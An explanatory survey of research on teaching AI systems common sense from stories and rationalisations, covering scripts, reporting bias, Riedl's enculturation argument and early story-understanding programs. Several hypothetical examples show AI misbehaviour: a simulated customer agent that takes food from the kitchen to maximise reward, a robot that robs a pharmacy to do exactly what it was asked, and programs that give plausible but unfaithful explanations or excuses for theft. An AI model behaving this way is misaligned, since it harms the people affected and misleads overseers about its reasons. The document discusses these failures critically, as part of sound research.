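# Teaching AI systems common sense through stories and rationalisation

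## What common sense, stories and rationalisation mean in AI

Common-sense knowledge is what nearly everyone in a society knows about everyday events, people and objects, and so rarely states. For example, lemons are sour, people have to be awake to eat, and restaurant customers pay after their meal and before leaving. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried since the 1950s to give computers this knowledge. One approach is to have machines learn from stories, at first stories that people wrote and more recently stories that other machines generated. A related approach has machines produce rationalisations, which are human-sounding reasons for what they did. Rationalisations are used to explain a machine's behaviour to its users and to train machines further. Both approaches assume that the way people talk about what they do contains knowledge that nobody has managed to write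 down directly.

### Common-sense knowledge and norms

Definitions of common sense vary. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects those in use and finds that most later papers rely on the one from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts. ConceptNet's creators meant the millions of basic facts that most people know and typically leave out of speech and writing. Lenat, who worked on an earlier database called Cyc, observed that stating such a fact to another person would probably confuse or insult them.

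Tests of common sense can easily drift into ordinary factual knowledge. Do and colleagues estimated that about 27% of the questions in one popular test of common sense, and 56% of those in its successor, required knowledge people learn from books or lessons, such as whether a male seahorse can give birth. Language models scored 4 to 7 percentage points lower on the questions that needed common sense.

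The "nearly everyone" in the definition should also be read with some caution. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, analysed the ratings that 2,046 people gave to 4,407 English statements, with about 23 people rating each. Of those who saw "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed, and every one of them expected most other people to agree. The 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" split twelve to nine. All the raters came from a single online labour platform, so opinions may well vary more across whole cultures. It makes more sense to speak of the common sense of a particular community than of common sense in general.

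A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how people should behave in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives examples ranging from rules against theft and breaking promises to rules for how close to stand to someone in conversation. Norms differ from habits. Another entry in the encyclopedia, *Social Norms* (2011), contrasts shared rules of fairness with brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to.

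An observer also cannot always infer a norm from behaviour. The same entry recounts an anthropologist's report that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers, hunted alone so that they would not have to share a catch. A machine that only counted what the Ik did would record no sharing and miss the norm of sharing that explained why they hunted alone.

### What a restaurant story leaves out

A two-sentence story might read, "John went to a restaurant and ordered lasagna. Later he paid and left." In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, the psychologists Bower, Black and Turner (1979) used a similar vignette and listed questions that any reader can answer, although the text doesn't state the answers: whether John ate, what he ate, whether he spoke to a waiter, whether he received a bill and what the bill was for. If John turns up later with tomato stains on his shirt, the reader can also guess how they got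 there.

The knowledge that fills the gaps is a script, which represents the usual events in a familiar situation and their order. In *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975), Schank sketched a restaurant script from the customer's point of view. It has roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier), a reason for the visit, and four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting. Each action creates the conditions for the next. A program with this script finds where each sentence of a story belongs in the sequence and adds the steps in between as assumptions, such as that John sat down. A sentence in which John asks the waitress to yell at the chef fits nowhere in the sequence, so the program handles it with a separate script for complaining. The sequence can branch, since a customer may order from a waiter or pick up food at a counter, but in Schank's account the branches rejoin at eating and paying,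 which define the situation.

Schank devised his script without running experiments, but people do seem to have something like it in memory. Bower and colleagues asked 33 Stanford students to list what people generally do in a restaurant. Of the 730 actions listed, only four were mentioned by just one student, though some agreement was to be expected among undergraduates at one university. In another experiment, 18 students read short stories about routine activities, did something else for 20 minutes, and then wrote down each story as exactly as they could. When they had read one story of a given type, 19% of the actions they recalled were script actions that the story had never mentioned. The figure was 31% with two stories of the same type and 28% with three. The students still recalled far more of what they had read than of what they had supplied, but they could not fully distinguish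 the two.

The experimenters in that study first asked students for a completely common, boring story about attending a lecture or visiting a doctor. The students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures, or to describe their frustration in the waiting room. They produced the routine only when the experimenters asked for a list of actions instead. This matters for teaching machines through stories, because storytellers tend to leave out the routine knowledge that machines lack.

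### The cost of writing it by hand

A programmer can write the routine by hand, which works but is slow. *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2012) cites 87 rules for a simple model of restaurant behaviour and more than 5,000 for a game about a school prom.

Mueller (2007) built the restaurant model. The program converted passages from the web and from American literature into templates, used a store of common-sense knowledge to build a model of each meal, and answered questions about it. According to *RESTKB* (2019), a paper on a later library of restaurant knowledge, the program could not handle several kinds of exceptional restaurant visit because it relied on fixed scripts.

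The prom game needed so many more rules because it deals with what people want from one another, which is harder to list than the order of courses. UC Santa Cruz's *prom week gameplay and social physics* (2011) explains that the rules determine which social actions characters want to take and how they respond to the actions of others. On the game's website, UC Santa Cruz gives the example that a shy character is less likely to do something outgoing. No single rule settles what a character does, so the designers had to write enough of them for their combined effect to resemble a teenager's behaviour. The 5,000 rules written for a prom are little help in simulating a different occasion, such as a funeral.

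Cheaper methods also had problems. Li and colleagues describe LifeNet, a database built from 600,000 statements by members of the public, whose makers admitted that the method tends to leave spotty coverage. Another group mined millions of personal blog stories for causes and effects, and found no statistically significant improvement when they went from one million stories to ten million. Part of the explanation is that people writing for others may leave out events that everyone knows, as the Stanford students inadvertently showed. Li and colleagues therefore paid people to write out the routine in plain sentences, and had a program combine many of these accounts into the kind of script that later work calls a plot graph. It consists of events, constraints on their order, and pairs of events that exclude each other.

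All of this predates large language models, which learn from far more text than anyone was mining in 2012. Only tests on those models can show whether the additional text makes up for the omissions.

### Reward, pretraining and fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which an agent (a program that takes actions) learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. The reward function sets how much reward an action or state earns. Suppose a simulated restaurant customer earns 10 points for obtaining a meal and loses 1 point for every step it takes. Queuing, ordering, waiting and paying take eight steps, for a total of 2 points. Walking into the kitchen and picking up a plate takes three steps, for a total of 7. After enough attempts, the agent will learn to take the plate from the kitchen. It is working as designed, but the reward function has no term for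 what other people expect of a customer. The designer can add penalties for theft, pushing past the queue and shouting at the waiter, but will soon be writing rules by hand again.

Language models start differently, with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Given the words "The waiter brought the soup and a", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually followed, perhaps "spoon", more probable. Repeating this across an enormous number of sentences gives the model a good deal of information about which things tend to go together, such as soup and spoons.

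Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A pretrained model might continue the line "This soup is cold" with a quarrel, because quarrels are common in fiction. If developers then train it on exchanges in which the waiter apologises and fetches a hot bowl, an apology becomes the more likely continuation. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the replies that people prefer. They can use a story at any of these stages, as one text among billions in pretraining, as a hand-picked example in fine-tuning, or as the basis for a reward in reinforcement learning.

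### Rationales and rationalisation

A rationale is a reason for an answer or action, stated in ordinary language. Rationalisation means producing a plausible rationale for an answer or action that is already fixed, whether or not the rationale gives the real cause. In everyday speech the word is mildly accusatory, but *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) uses it neutrally, for explanations of a machine's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". The paper starts from the observation that people may lack full conscious access to their own reasons, yet when pressed they come up with a likely one, and others accept it as some insight into their minds.

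Ehsan and colleagues have a practical reason for letting machines do the same. An agent trained by reinforcement learning could accurately report that its chosen action had the highest estimated value in the current state, but that is no use to most people. They built their rationalising agent from the remarks of people thinking aloud while playing the arcade game Frogger, so it produces the sort of sentence a player might say about dodging a car. They acknowledge that the method sacrifices absolute accuracy for a quick and readable answer, and that it may need to be combined with other kinds of explanation where accuracy matters.

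A rationale can be plausible without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. A faithful explanation correctly reports what caused the system's output. Suppose a restaurant's booking program seats a couple beside the kitchen door and displays the message that all the window tables were reserved. The couple will probably believe it, so the rationale is plausible. But if the program actually ranked customers by how much they were likely to spend, the rationale is not faithful.

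Whether a rationale justifies the action is a separate question from whether it is faithful. Prior reservations would have been a good reason to give the couple the table by the door, if there had been any. The message "We expect you to spend very little" would have been faithful, but it would not have justified the seating, at least to the couple.

People often confuse these questions. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning by the researcher Camburu that faithfulness is not the same as giving the correct argument for a task, since the correct argument exists independently of how any model reached its answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an interpretation can also be convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the interpretation faithful. A survey can establish that people find a rationale convincing, but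 establishing what caused the output requires examining or interfering with the system itself. Jacovi and Goldberg add that when developers train a separate component on human explanations to explain a model's decisions, the results are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. Where the faithfulness of an explanation carries legal consequences, they warn, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

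### Knowing, judging and acting

Learning from stories can also mean gaining any of three abilities. The first is knowing what usually happens, for instance predicting that a customer pays before leaving. The second is judging what is acceptable roughly as people in the relevant community would, for instance that leaving without paying is wrong. The third is acting accordingly, which here means paying. Success at one does not show that a system has the next.

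Schank's examples show that a program can understand what people do without being able to judge whether it is right. In one of his stories, a man wants to become chief supervisor at his plant and decides to get some arsenic. Readers understand this at once, but a program would need to know what people do with arsenic and why a rival's death might open up a post. It could know all this without knowing that poisoning colleagues is wrong. Schank's general plan for getting an object that someone else controls lists asking and bargaining alongside stealing and threatening. The list is a fair description of how people obtain things, but it isn't a guide to conduct. Similarly, a model that learns from stories full of theft learns, among other things, how people steal.

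An agent may also fail to act on its judgements simply because nothing connects them to its actions. The simulated customer in the kitchen could have a second component that labels "taking a stranger's dinner" as unacceptable every time someone asks. The agent would still go on taking dinners unless that label affected its reward or otherwise influenced its choice of action. Judgement cannot safely be inferred from behaviour either, since a customer that pays only because the door stays locked until it does has not shown any judgement about paying.

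The gap between the norms people profess and how they act is well documented, though it does not always run in the same direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1934 report of widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States alongside tolerant behaviour, and a 1969 study in which discrimination depended mainly on what people thought society expected of them, and less on what they personally thought right. These findings do not transfer to machines, which may fail for quite different reasons, but they are still a reason to be wary of assuming that a good score on moral questions predicts behaviour.

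There are several kinds of evidence on stories and rationalisation. Theoretical arguments give reasons to expect stories to carry norms, and reasons to doubt it, but they don't measure anything. Demonstration programs show that a method can work at least once, in a setting its builders chose. Experiments with simulated agents measure whether a story changes what an agent does, in worlds simple enough for the researcher to count every action. Tests that compare a model's answers with people's give evidence of what the model knows and how it judges, but hardly any of how it acts. Training experiments vary the stories or reasons that a model learns from and measure the difference, so they provide the best evidence about causes. Studies with people can show how users receive a rationale, but tests of faithfulness have to examine the system itself. Public use exposes a system to questions its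 builders did not anticipate, but without a control group.

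## Theoretical arguments about stories and rationalisation as sources of common sense

In *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977), Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson argued that understanding a story depends on stored knowledge of how the events it describes usually go. Readers of a restaurant story, for example, fill in steps that the text never states, so they must already know what usually happens in a restaurant.

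This is a good reason to think that readers need the knowledge, but it doesn't show how they hold it, since they might work out some of the missing steps as they read. It also poses a problem for teaching machines through stories, because a machine that starts with no scripts can't get from the text what human readers supply themselves.

### The strong story hypothesis

Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in *The Strong Story Hypothesis and the Directed Perception Hypothesis* (2011) that the mechanisms that let people tell, understand and recombine stories separate human intelligence from that of other primates. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, he supposed that humans gained an ability to combine two concepts into a third without disturbing either. This let them describe events, then string the descriptions into stories, then move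 backwards and forwards through remembered stories to explain and predict. Finally, they could combine old stories into new ones about things nobody had witnessed, which Winston took to be the origin of imagination. In *The Right Way* (2012), he presented the first part of this account as a separate "inner language" hypothesis on which the strong story hypothesis depends.

Winston's main evidence is that human education is full of stories, from fairy tales to the cases that students of law and medicine discuss. But this would also be true if stories were just a convenient way to package knowledge that people could handle in other forms. The evolutionary part of his argument rests on what he himself called the speculations of paleoanthropologists.

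The hypothesis does not imply that a machine could get common sense by reading, and Winston thought it could not. He recalled a friend telling him never to wear gloves when using a table saw. The advice puzzled him until he imagined a glove catching in the blade. From such cases he drew a companion hypothesis, that people get much of their common sense by directing their perception at real or imagined events. He advised against relying on the web for common sense, because people know a great deal that nobody has told them or written down. The table saw is an imperfect example, since printed warnings about gloves are easy to find, but Winston understood the danger without having read one. He thought a system given only text would lack that ability.

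### Riedl's enculturation argument

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues for teaching machines through stories. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Riedl, 2019) gives the example of a sick person who asks a robot to fetch a prescription drug as quickly as possible. The robot goes behind the pharmacy counter, takes the drug and comes home. The robot has done exactly what its owner asked, but it has committed robbery. Riedl blames the owner, who left part of the goal unstated because another person would have known it.

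Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, calls his remedy machine enculturation, meaning that developers instil a society's norms, customs, values and etiquette in a computer. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Nobody can write out all of a society's values and conventions by hand.
- People who tell stories put those values into what their characters do, usually without spelling them out.
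- Machine learning is good at finding whatever recurs across a large number of examples.
- Therefore a machine that can understand a society's stories can learn the values its members hold tacitly, and a machine that acts on those values will tend not to harm or offend people.

In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) offered the first half of that conclusion as a hypothesis. Riedl also lists some advantages of stories over demonstrations, in which a person shows a machine what to do. Stories can include a character's thoughts, which a camera can't record. They can also cover situations absent from the machine's own environment. And people don't need training to tell stories, because they already know how.

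The opening premise is easy to accept because the lists of rules for restaurants and school proms are long and expensive. Most of the disagreement is about the two middle premises, since what recurs in stories may not be what a society does or values. The conclusion also assumes that a system that has learned values will act on them. Riedl and Harrison tried to address this with Quixote, a program that turns stories into a reward function.

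### Reporting bias

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) challenged the assumption that how often people write about something reflects how often it happens. They called this discrepancy "reporting bias". Their program Knext, which extracts general claims from books, news and blogs, learned almost a million times that a person may have eyes and fewer than 1,600 times that a person may have a spleen. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time".

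Their crash figures give an idea of how large the distortion can be. The last column below divides the number of mentions by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | Crashes (United States, 2006) | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The mentions include crashes from any year or country, so the ratios are rough, but this is unlikely to explain why planes get more than two thousand times as many mentions per crash as motorcycles.

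Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. People leave out what their audience already knows, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed about conversation in general, and they talk about what their audience will find interesting. For example, people mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two.

An invented example shows how this distorts estimates made by counting mentions. Suppose 10,000 people eat at restaurants and each writes an account of the evening. Of these people, 9,900 pay and 100 run off without paying, so the true rate of running off is 1%. Paying is dull, so only one payer in a hundred mentions it, which gives 99 mentions. Running off makes a good anecdote, so 80 of the 100 who do it include it. A program that counts the mentions finds 179 in total, 80 of them about running off, and estimates that about 45% of customers don't pay.

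The general rule is that the odds in the text equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two rates of mention:

(100 ÷ 9,900) × (0.80 ÷ 0.01) = 80 ÷ 99

More text would not improve the estimate. Ten times as many accounts would contain 800 mentions of running off and 990 of paying, which still gives 45%. The program could correct its estimate given the ratio of the rates, but that ratio would have to come from outside the text. The program also does not use the 9,821 accounts that mention neither outcome. A human reader would assume that those customers paid, and would nearly always be right.

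A system can recover some of what people leave out. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do break. Riedl makes a similar point about stories, which often reveal what is normal by describing an unexpected obstacle in an otherwise typical situation. Someone who writes that a customer "ran off without paying" implies that customers are supposed to pay. A system that could interpret the phrase would learn the right norm from the same accounts that mislead a program that only counts how often events are mentioned. Gordon and Van Durme consider such methods only a partial solution, and suggest that at worst reporting bias may limit how much human knowledge anyone can learn from text. People hardly ever write down, for example, that an object can't be in two places at once.

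The argument was about programs that tallied claims. A language model takes the surrounding words into account, so it is better placed to use phrases like "without paying", although it learns from the same lopsided text.

Riedl acknowledges this problem, observing that a news report of a bank robbery contains only what made that robbery newsworthy, and that in some sense all stories worth telling are outliers. He proposes paying members of the public for typical stories, as Li and colleagues did, and using children's books and programmes about things like going to the doctor or the first day of school. This probably works for routines, but it gives up part of the argument's appeal, which was that a culture had already written the training material. Somebody has to decide which situations to cover, as with hand-written rules.

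### Villains and exceptional events

Stories are also full of people behaving badly. In *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), a segment of the American radio show Science Friday, the host objected that anyone who learned from television would think everything was about shooting, cops and robbers. Riedl replied that only a small minority of a society's stories have antiheroes, and that a learning system will pick up the themes it sees most often. When the host brought up the fraudster Bernie Madoff, Riedl said that antagonists tend to get what they deserve, so a machine should in theory be able to learn that certain behaviour leads to bad outcomes.

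The reply about frequency is vulnerable to reporting bias. Murder is common in fiction because readers like murder mysteries, and other themes can recur because people fear them. The reply about antagonists is better, but it requires the machine to work out who the antagonist is and why things went badly for him. Riedl said in the same interview that it is hard for a program to identify the morals and values in a story. A machine might also draw different lessons from a thief's arrest, such as that stealing is wrong or that thieves should avoid leaving fingerprints.

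A protagonist isn't always a good example either. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) tested Quixote on stories of a bank robbery and counted it as a success when the characters acted out the robbery as the stories described. That was a reasonable test of whether the program follows stories, but it means that any good conduct has to come from the choice of stories. Riedl told a radio host that developers should not pick and choose, because they might accidentally reinforce certain behaviours. That advice is hard to reconcile with commissioning typical stories and favouring children's books, unless those are temporary measures until machines understand stories better.

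### From what people do to what they should do

Even an unbiased record of behaviour would not by itself establish how people ought to behave. The philosopher David Hume noted in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. On this objection, stories can teach a machine that people in a certain society queue, or that they disapprove of those who don't, but the machine needs a further premise to conclude that anyone should queue.

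In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) openly state their version of that premise, that most human behaviour is ethical. Their method penalises an agent for favouring actions that people almost never take, and rewards it for moving towards actions that people strongly prefer. This would discourage queue-jumping quite well, but it would also discourage donating a kidney to a stranger and, on many roads, encourage speeding. Their experiments can't show how often the premise fails, because they chose ethical rules in advance and generated the "human" data from them. In one simulation, a robot crosses a room full of babies to fetch some milk, and the simulated humans avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones with 95% probability.

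Riedl defends his approach as aiming at something more modest than moral truth. He wants agents to follow the conventions of the society they work in, which he argues often exist to prevent conflict. In a remark in a LessWrong post about Riedl and Harrison's paper, he said that Quixote had not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating its stories. According to Georgia Tech's press release, also titled *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), he regarded the technique as a primitive first step toward general moral reasoning.

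That seems an adequate answer for a robot in a pharmacy, but much less so where a society's stories endorse something terrible, as many did with slavery. Riedl agrees that societies differ and would collect stories from each place where a machine will work, but this gives the machine local values whether or not they are good. A preference that nobody has stated is also hard to question. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticised a related approach, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of behaviour. They argued that social coordination and moral reasoning between people and machines require a system that can represent norms explicitly. The same criticism applies to an agent that has learned only to prefer what characters in stories do, since it can't state which norm it is following.

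### Skills that stories leave out

Wu and Lin raised the more practical objection that stories may not be detailed enough to describe sophisticated behaviour such as driving. For example, a storyteller writes that Sally drove to the pharmacy without recording each turn of the wheel.

Harrison and Riedl argue that stories only need to supply the main events. The agent can then use reinforcement learning to find the actions that lead from one event to the next. If a character in a story enters a shop, for example, the agent can learn for itself how to get to the door.

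This works as long as the route to the door doesn't matter to anyone else. In driving, many norms concern what happens between the events, such as how closely to follow the car in front and when to let someone merge. An agent that fills the gap with the most efficient sequence of actions can break these norms, repeating on a smaller scale the mistake of the robot that robbed the pharmacy. Riedl suggests that learning from stories together with video or illustrations could supply some of the missing knowledge, an idea closer to Winston's view that common sense depends on perception.

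### Reasons people make up

Riedl, like Ehsan and colleagues, defends machine rationalisation by arguing that people also make up plausible reasons after the fact. On this view, a machine that does the same meets the ordinary human standard.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave the best-known evidence that people misreport the causes of their behaviour in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. The study can't establish why any particular shopper chose as she did, but any shopper who cited better quality was citing a difference that did not exist.

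Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation fall back on shared theories about why people do things, and they noted that outside observers often give the same explanations as the participants. If the reasons people give are unreliable evidence of what caused their behaviour, a machine that imitates them would not obviously explain its own behaviour any better. But these reasons are quite good evidence of common sense. A shopper who praises the knit shows what people around her consider a good reason to buy stockings, which is the kind of knowledge that developers want machines to have.

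The psychologist Fiery Cushman went further in *Rationalization is Rational* (2020), arguing that making up reasons is useful to the person who does it. He observes that instinct, habit and social norms guide much of what people do, without any calculation of costs and benefits. These influences often contain good information, because evolution, experience or a culture has shaped them. When someone acts on one of them and then invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, the invention can turn that information into a form the person can reason with. Suppose a cook washes his hands only because everyone in his family does. Asked why, he says that dirty hands make people ill. This belief didn't cause him to wash them, but it is true, and it may lead him to wash the chopping board too. Cushman calls rationalisation a useful fiction for this reason.

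In replies published with the article, Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel objected that Cushman's account does not describe the typical case of rationalisation and obscures some of its harmful consequences. Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that when people rationalise to relieve the discomfort of having acted against their own standards, the function is to protect their view of themselves, not to pass information from one mental process to another. If they are right, a collection of the reasons people give for their actions will include many excuses.

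Cushman's argument also depends on the original behaviour having been sensible. If it wasn't, a rationale for it may be poor training material. A shopper who wrongly credits the knit for a choice of stockings ends up with a false belief about them. A simulated customer that takes a plate from the restaurant kitchen could explain that the staff looked busy and it wanted to save them trouble, and training another machine on that explanation would teach it an excuse for theft.

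### Building values in from the start

A more recent proposal is to use machine-written stories at the very beginning of training. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, object to the usual order, in which a language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining and developers add values afterwards. They compare this to "putting lipstick on a pig" and argue that the values are superficial, since users can often get around them with a cleverly worded request and harmless-looking fine-tuning can remove them by accident. They infer that skills and values would be much harder to separate if a model learned them together from the first word of training.

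One proposal is to have existing language models rewrite the training text as the experience of a single narrator, since there is far too much text for people to rewrite. The model being trained would receive *Moby Dick* as an account by someone who has sat down to read it. An encyclopedia article on forestry might become a conversation with a kind grandfather who explains how to look after a forest and why it matters. The narrator would take part in social life as a student, friend or relative. The material would go from simple to complex, with definitions of honesty long before dilemmas in medicine or law.

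The proposal deals with reporting bias better than Riedl's does, at least in principle, because developers can instruct a machine to write down the routine details that a human author would skip. It does not answer the is-ought objection. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to commit to a set of values at the start, and that stating values precisely is notoriously difficult. They reply that the text can convey values without a formal list, just as children can become decent without being able to recite any rules. But the values would come from the model that does the rewriting, which acquired them by the method Aydin and colleagues criticise. They think this is safe because nobody would be trying to manipulate that model while it works. They may be right about that, but the absence of manipulation would not correct any mistakes in the values themselves.

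The paper's central claim, that skills and values learned together are hard to separate, is plausible, but the paper reports no experiments to support it. One reason for doubt is that a model that learns to predict an account of someone reading *Moby Dick* still has to predict what Captain Ahab says, so it still learns to produce the speech of a man who sacrifices his crew to an obsession. The narrator might become the model's default character without being the only one it can play. The comparison with children doesn't settle the question either, and the paper warns against relying on it too heavily. It offers its ideas for consideration, and suggests that early training in values could serve as an extra layer of protection if it is not enough alone.

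### Questions that need measurement

Several of these disputes depend on quantities that nobody can work out by argument. In the restaurant example, an invented ratio of 80 to 1 between the two rates of mention turned a true rate of 1% into an estimate of 45%. With a ratio of 2 to 1, the estimate would have been about 2%, and reporting bias would hardly matter. The real ratio presumably differs for every kind of event, as does a model's ability to correct for it using phrases like "without paying". Similarly, to find out whether a model trained on first-person stories keeps its values under pressure, researchers would have to compare a model trained on the rewritten text with one trained on the original.

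The is-ought objection is different, because measurement would not resolve it. Even if a researcher established exactly which norms a model had learned from a society's stories, someone would still have to decide whether those norms are right.

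## Demonstration programs that drew common sense from stories

Programmers wrote common sense by hand into the earliest programs for understanding stories, and used stories only to test whether they had written enough. Later researchers instead had programs extract common sense from collections of stories.

### Janet, Jack and the paints

Charniak (1972), in *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension*, tried to work out how people answer questions about children's stories. In his example, Janet wants Jack's paints. She looks at the picture he is painting and tells him the paints make it look funny. Most children could explain that she hopes to get the paints, but nothing in the text connects her wish with her remark. The reader has to know that people may give something up once they think it is no good, and that Janet may not mean what she says.

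Charniak's model related the story to stored knowledge about the world and was designed to generate and answer important questions along the way. When a topic came up in the story, the model activated pieces of knowledge about it, which Charniak called demons, and kept them ready to help interpret later lines.

The more knowledge such a program has, the harder it is to find the right piece. Three years later, in *Organization and Inference in a Frame-Like System of Common Sense Knowledge*, Charniak proposed sorting the knowledge into frames. A frame, much like a script, holds what people know about one stereotyped topic, such as shopping at a supermarket or taking a bath. The program would also keep track of how far the activity had got, so it would detect something odd if Jack took his shopping out to the car and then fetched a shopping cart.

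Some of Charniak's examples are harder. In one, Jack is partway round the supermarket when a wheel of his cart sticks, so he gets a second cart and finishes his shopping. Any reader will assume that he moved his groceries to the second cart, though this isn't stated in the story. A list of steps doesn't help much in explaining why he moved them, because he had already put those groceries in a cart. To explain the move, the program needs the facts that a cart is for carrying things and that things have to be in the cart to be carried. Charniak therefore proposed a separate frame for carrying things in carts, which the supermarket frame would refer to. The same frame explains why Jack wouldn't bother to put a packet of gum in his cart if he picked it up at the checkout.

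Charniak wanted knowledge that a machine could use both to understand a shopping trip and to go on one, and he thought frames suited this better than demons. The 1975 paper presented a design, which he tried out on stories he had made up. He also set aside the problem of turning English sentences into a form a program could reason about.

### A lobster dinner at Yale

SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism, was a program at Yale University that read English. *What Makes SAM Run?* (Lehnert, 1975) describes how it answered questions about a story in which John goes to a restaurant. The hostess seats him and gives him a menu, and the waiter comes to the table. John orders lobster and gets it quickly. He leaves a large tip and then leaves the restaurant.

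The story doesn't mention John eating, asking for the bill or paying it. SAM filled these gaps from a restaurant script like the one Schank had sketched. It converted each sentence into a representation of its meaning, so that "walked into" and "came into" would match the same pattern. The opening sentence matched the restaurant script, with John as the customer. John ordered lobster, so SAM substituted lobster for the meal in the script. It then matched the tip to a step near the end of the script. Between being served and leaving a tip, the script had the customer eating and the waiter bringing the bill, so SAM added these events to its record of the story.

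When asked what happened when John ate the lobster, SAM replied that John indicated to the waiter that he wanted the bill, received it, remembered the quick service and left a large tip. It also answered that John had paid and had "probably" enjoyed the lobster.

SAM answered questions about reasons using an ordered list of the customer's goals, with eating as the main one. For a smaller goal, it named the next goal that the smaller one served. For example, it answered that John went to the restaurant so that he could eat, and that he paid so that he could leave. The second answer is a little strange, since most people would say that he paid because he owed the money. SAM's builders did treat a meal as an exchange of obligations, and the program used this to predict what the next sentence might be about.

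SAM could also handle some stories about meals that went badly. Given a story in which John sits down, gets mad and leaves, it added that no waiter had come to his table. This is a sensible guess, though he could equally have been angry about the prices. In another story, a thief picks John's pocket on the subway, so he can't pay for his lasagne and has to wash dishes. SAM handled this story too, but its programmers had written a routine for pickpockets in advance.

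Stories its programmers had not anticipated were much harder. In one of Lehnert's examples, John's chair collapses, he breaks his wrist and he sues the restaurant. In another, the waiter drops a hamburger on the floor on the way from the kitchen, and John eats it. A reader would suppose that John didn't see it fall. A program would have to detect that something unusual had happened, infer that customers normally refuse food that has been on the floor, and explain why this one didn't. Even detecting the unusual is difficult, because smoke that would be alarming if it came from a wall is normal from the barbecue pit in a steak house. Lehnert considered these problems far from resolved.

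### PAM and Genesis

Writing more scripts would not have solved this. Schank and Abelson conceded in *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, that nobody could write one for every story. They could imagine a script for being pulled over by the police, and another for what to do when a teacher is about to give you a B. But people also cope with situations they have never encountered, so they must have more general knowledge about what others want and how they go about getting it.

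Robert Wilensky's program PAM (Plan Applier Mechanism), also at Yale, was an attempt to use that kind of knowledge. PAM looked for a goal that a character might have and a plan that would explain the character's actions. For example, a hungry woman might pick up a restaurant guide and get into her car. Her hunger suggests that she wants to eat, the guide can tell her where to go, and the car can take her there. The advantage over scripts is that the rule about cars would work just as well in a story about going to hospital. But somebody still had to write all the rules, and rules this general can support more than one explanation, such as that the woman is returning the guide to a friend before dinner.

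Winston's Genesis, a later program, also relied on rules that people wrote. It read short plot summaries in simple English, including one of *Macbeth*. Some rules drew direct conclusions, such as that a character who is killed is dead. Others suggested a motive when the summary didn't give one. Genesis then searched the resulting chains of cause and effect for larger patterns. It could find revenge, for instance, by looking for one character harming another, which leads the second to harm the first. It could report that *Macbeth* involved revenge even if the summary never used the word. This goes further than adding a missing restaurant bill, but Genesis used its builders' definition of revenge rather than learning one from the stories.

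### Learning scripts from the news

Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky avoided writing scripts by hand in their 2008 work on what they called narrative event chains. Their program searched news articles for verbs that tended to involve the same person. If many articles describe someone being arrested, charged and convicted, for example, those three events probably belong together. A second stage, trained on text with time clues such as the words "before" and "after", estimated which events came first. The result was a partly ordered set of events around one central character. This works well for subjects that newspapers cover, such as criminal trials, but Li and colleagues pointed out that one would not expect to learn from the news how to take someone on a date to the cinema.

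### How Scheherazade builds a plot graph

Li and colleagues developed a system, later called Scheherazade, that collects the missing stories by asking people to write them. A person first names a situation and lists the characters, such as a customer and a cashier. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then write short accounts of how the situation usually goes, for about $0.60 each. Their instructions are to use names instead of pronouns, put one activity in each sentence, use one verb per sentence and avoid "if". The resulting stories are dull, but they avoid several problems that computers of the time handled badly.

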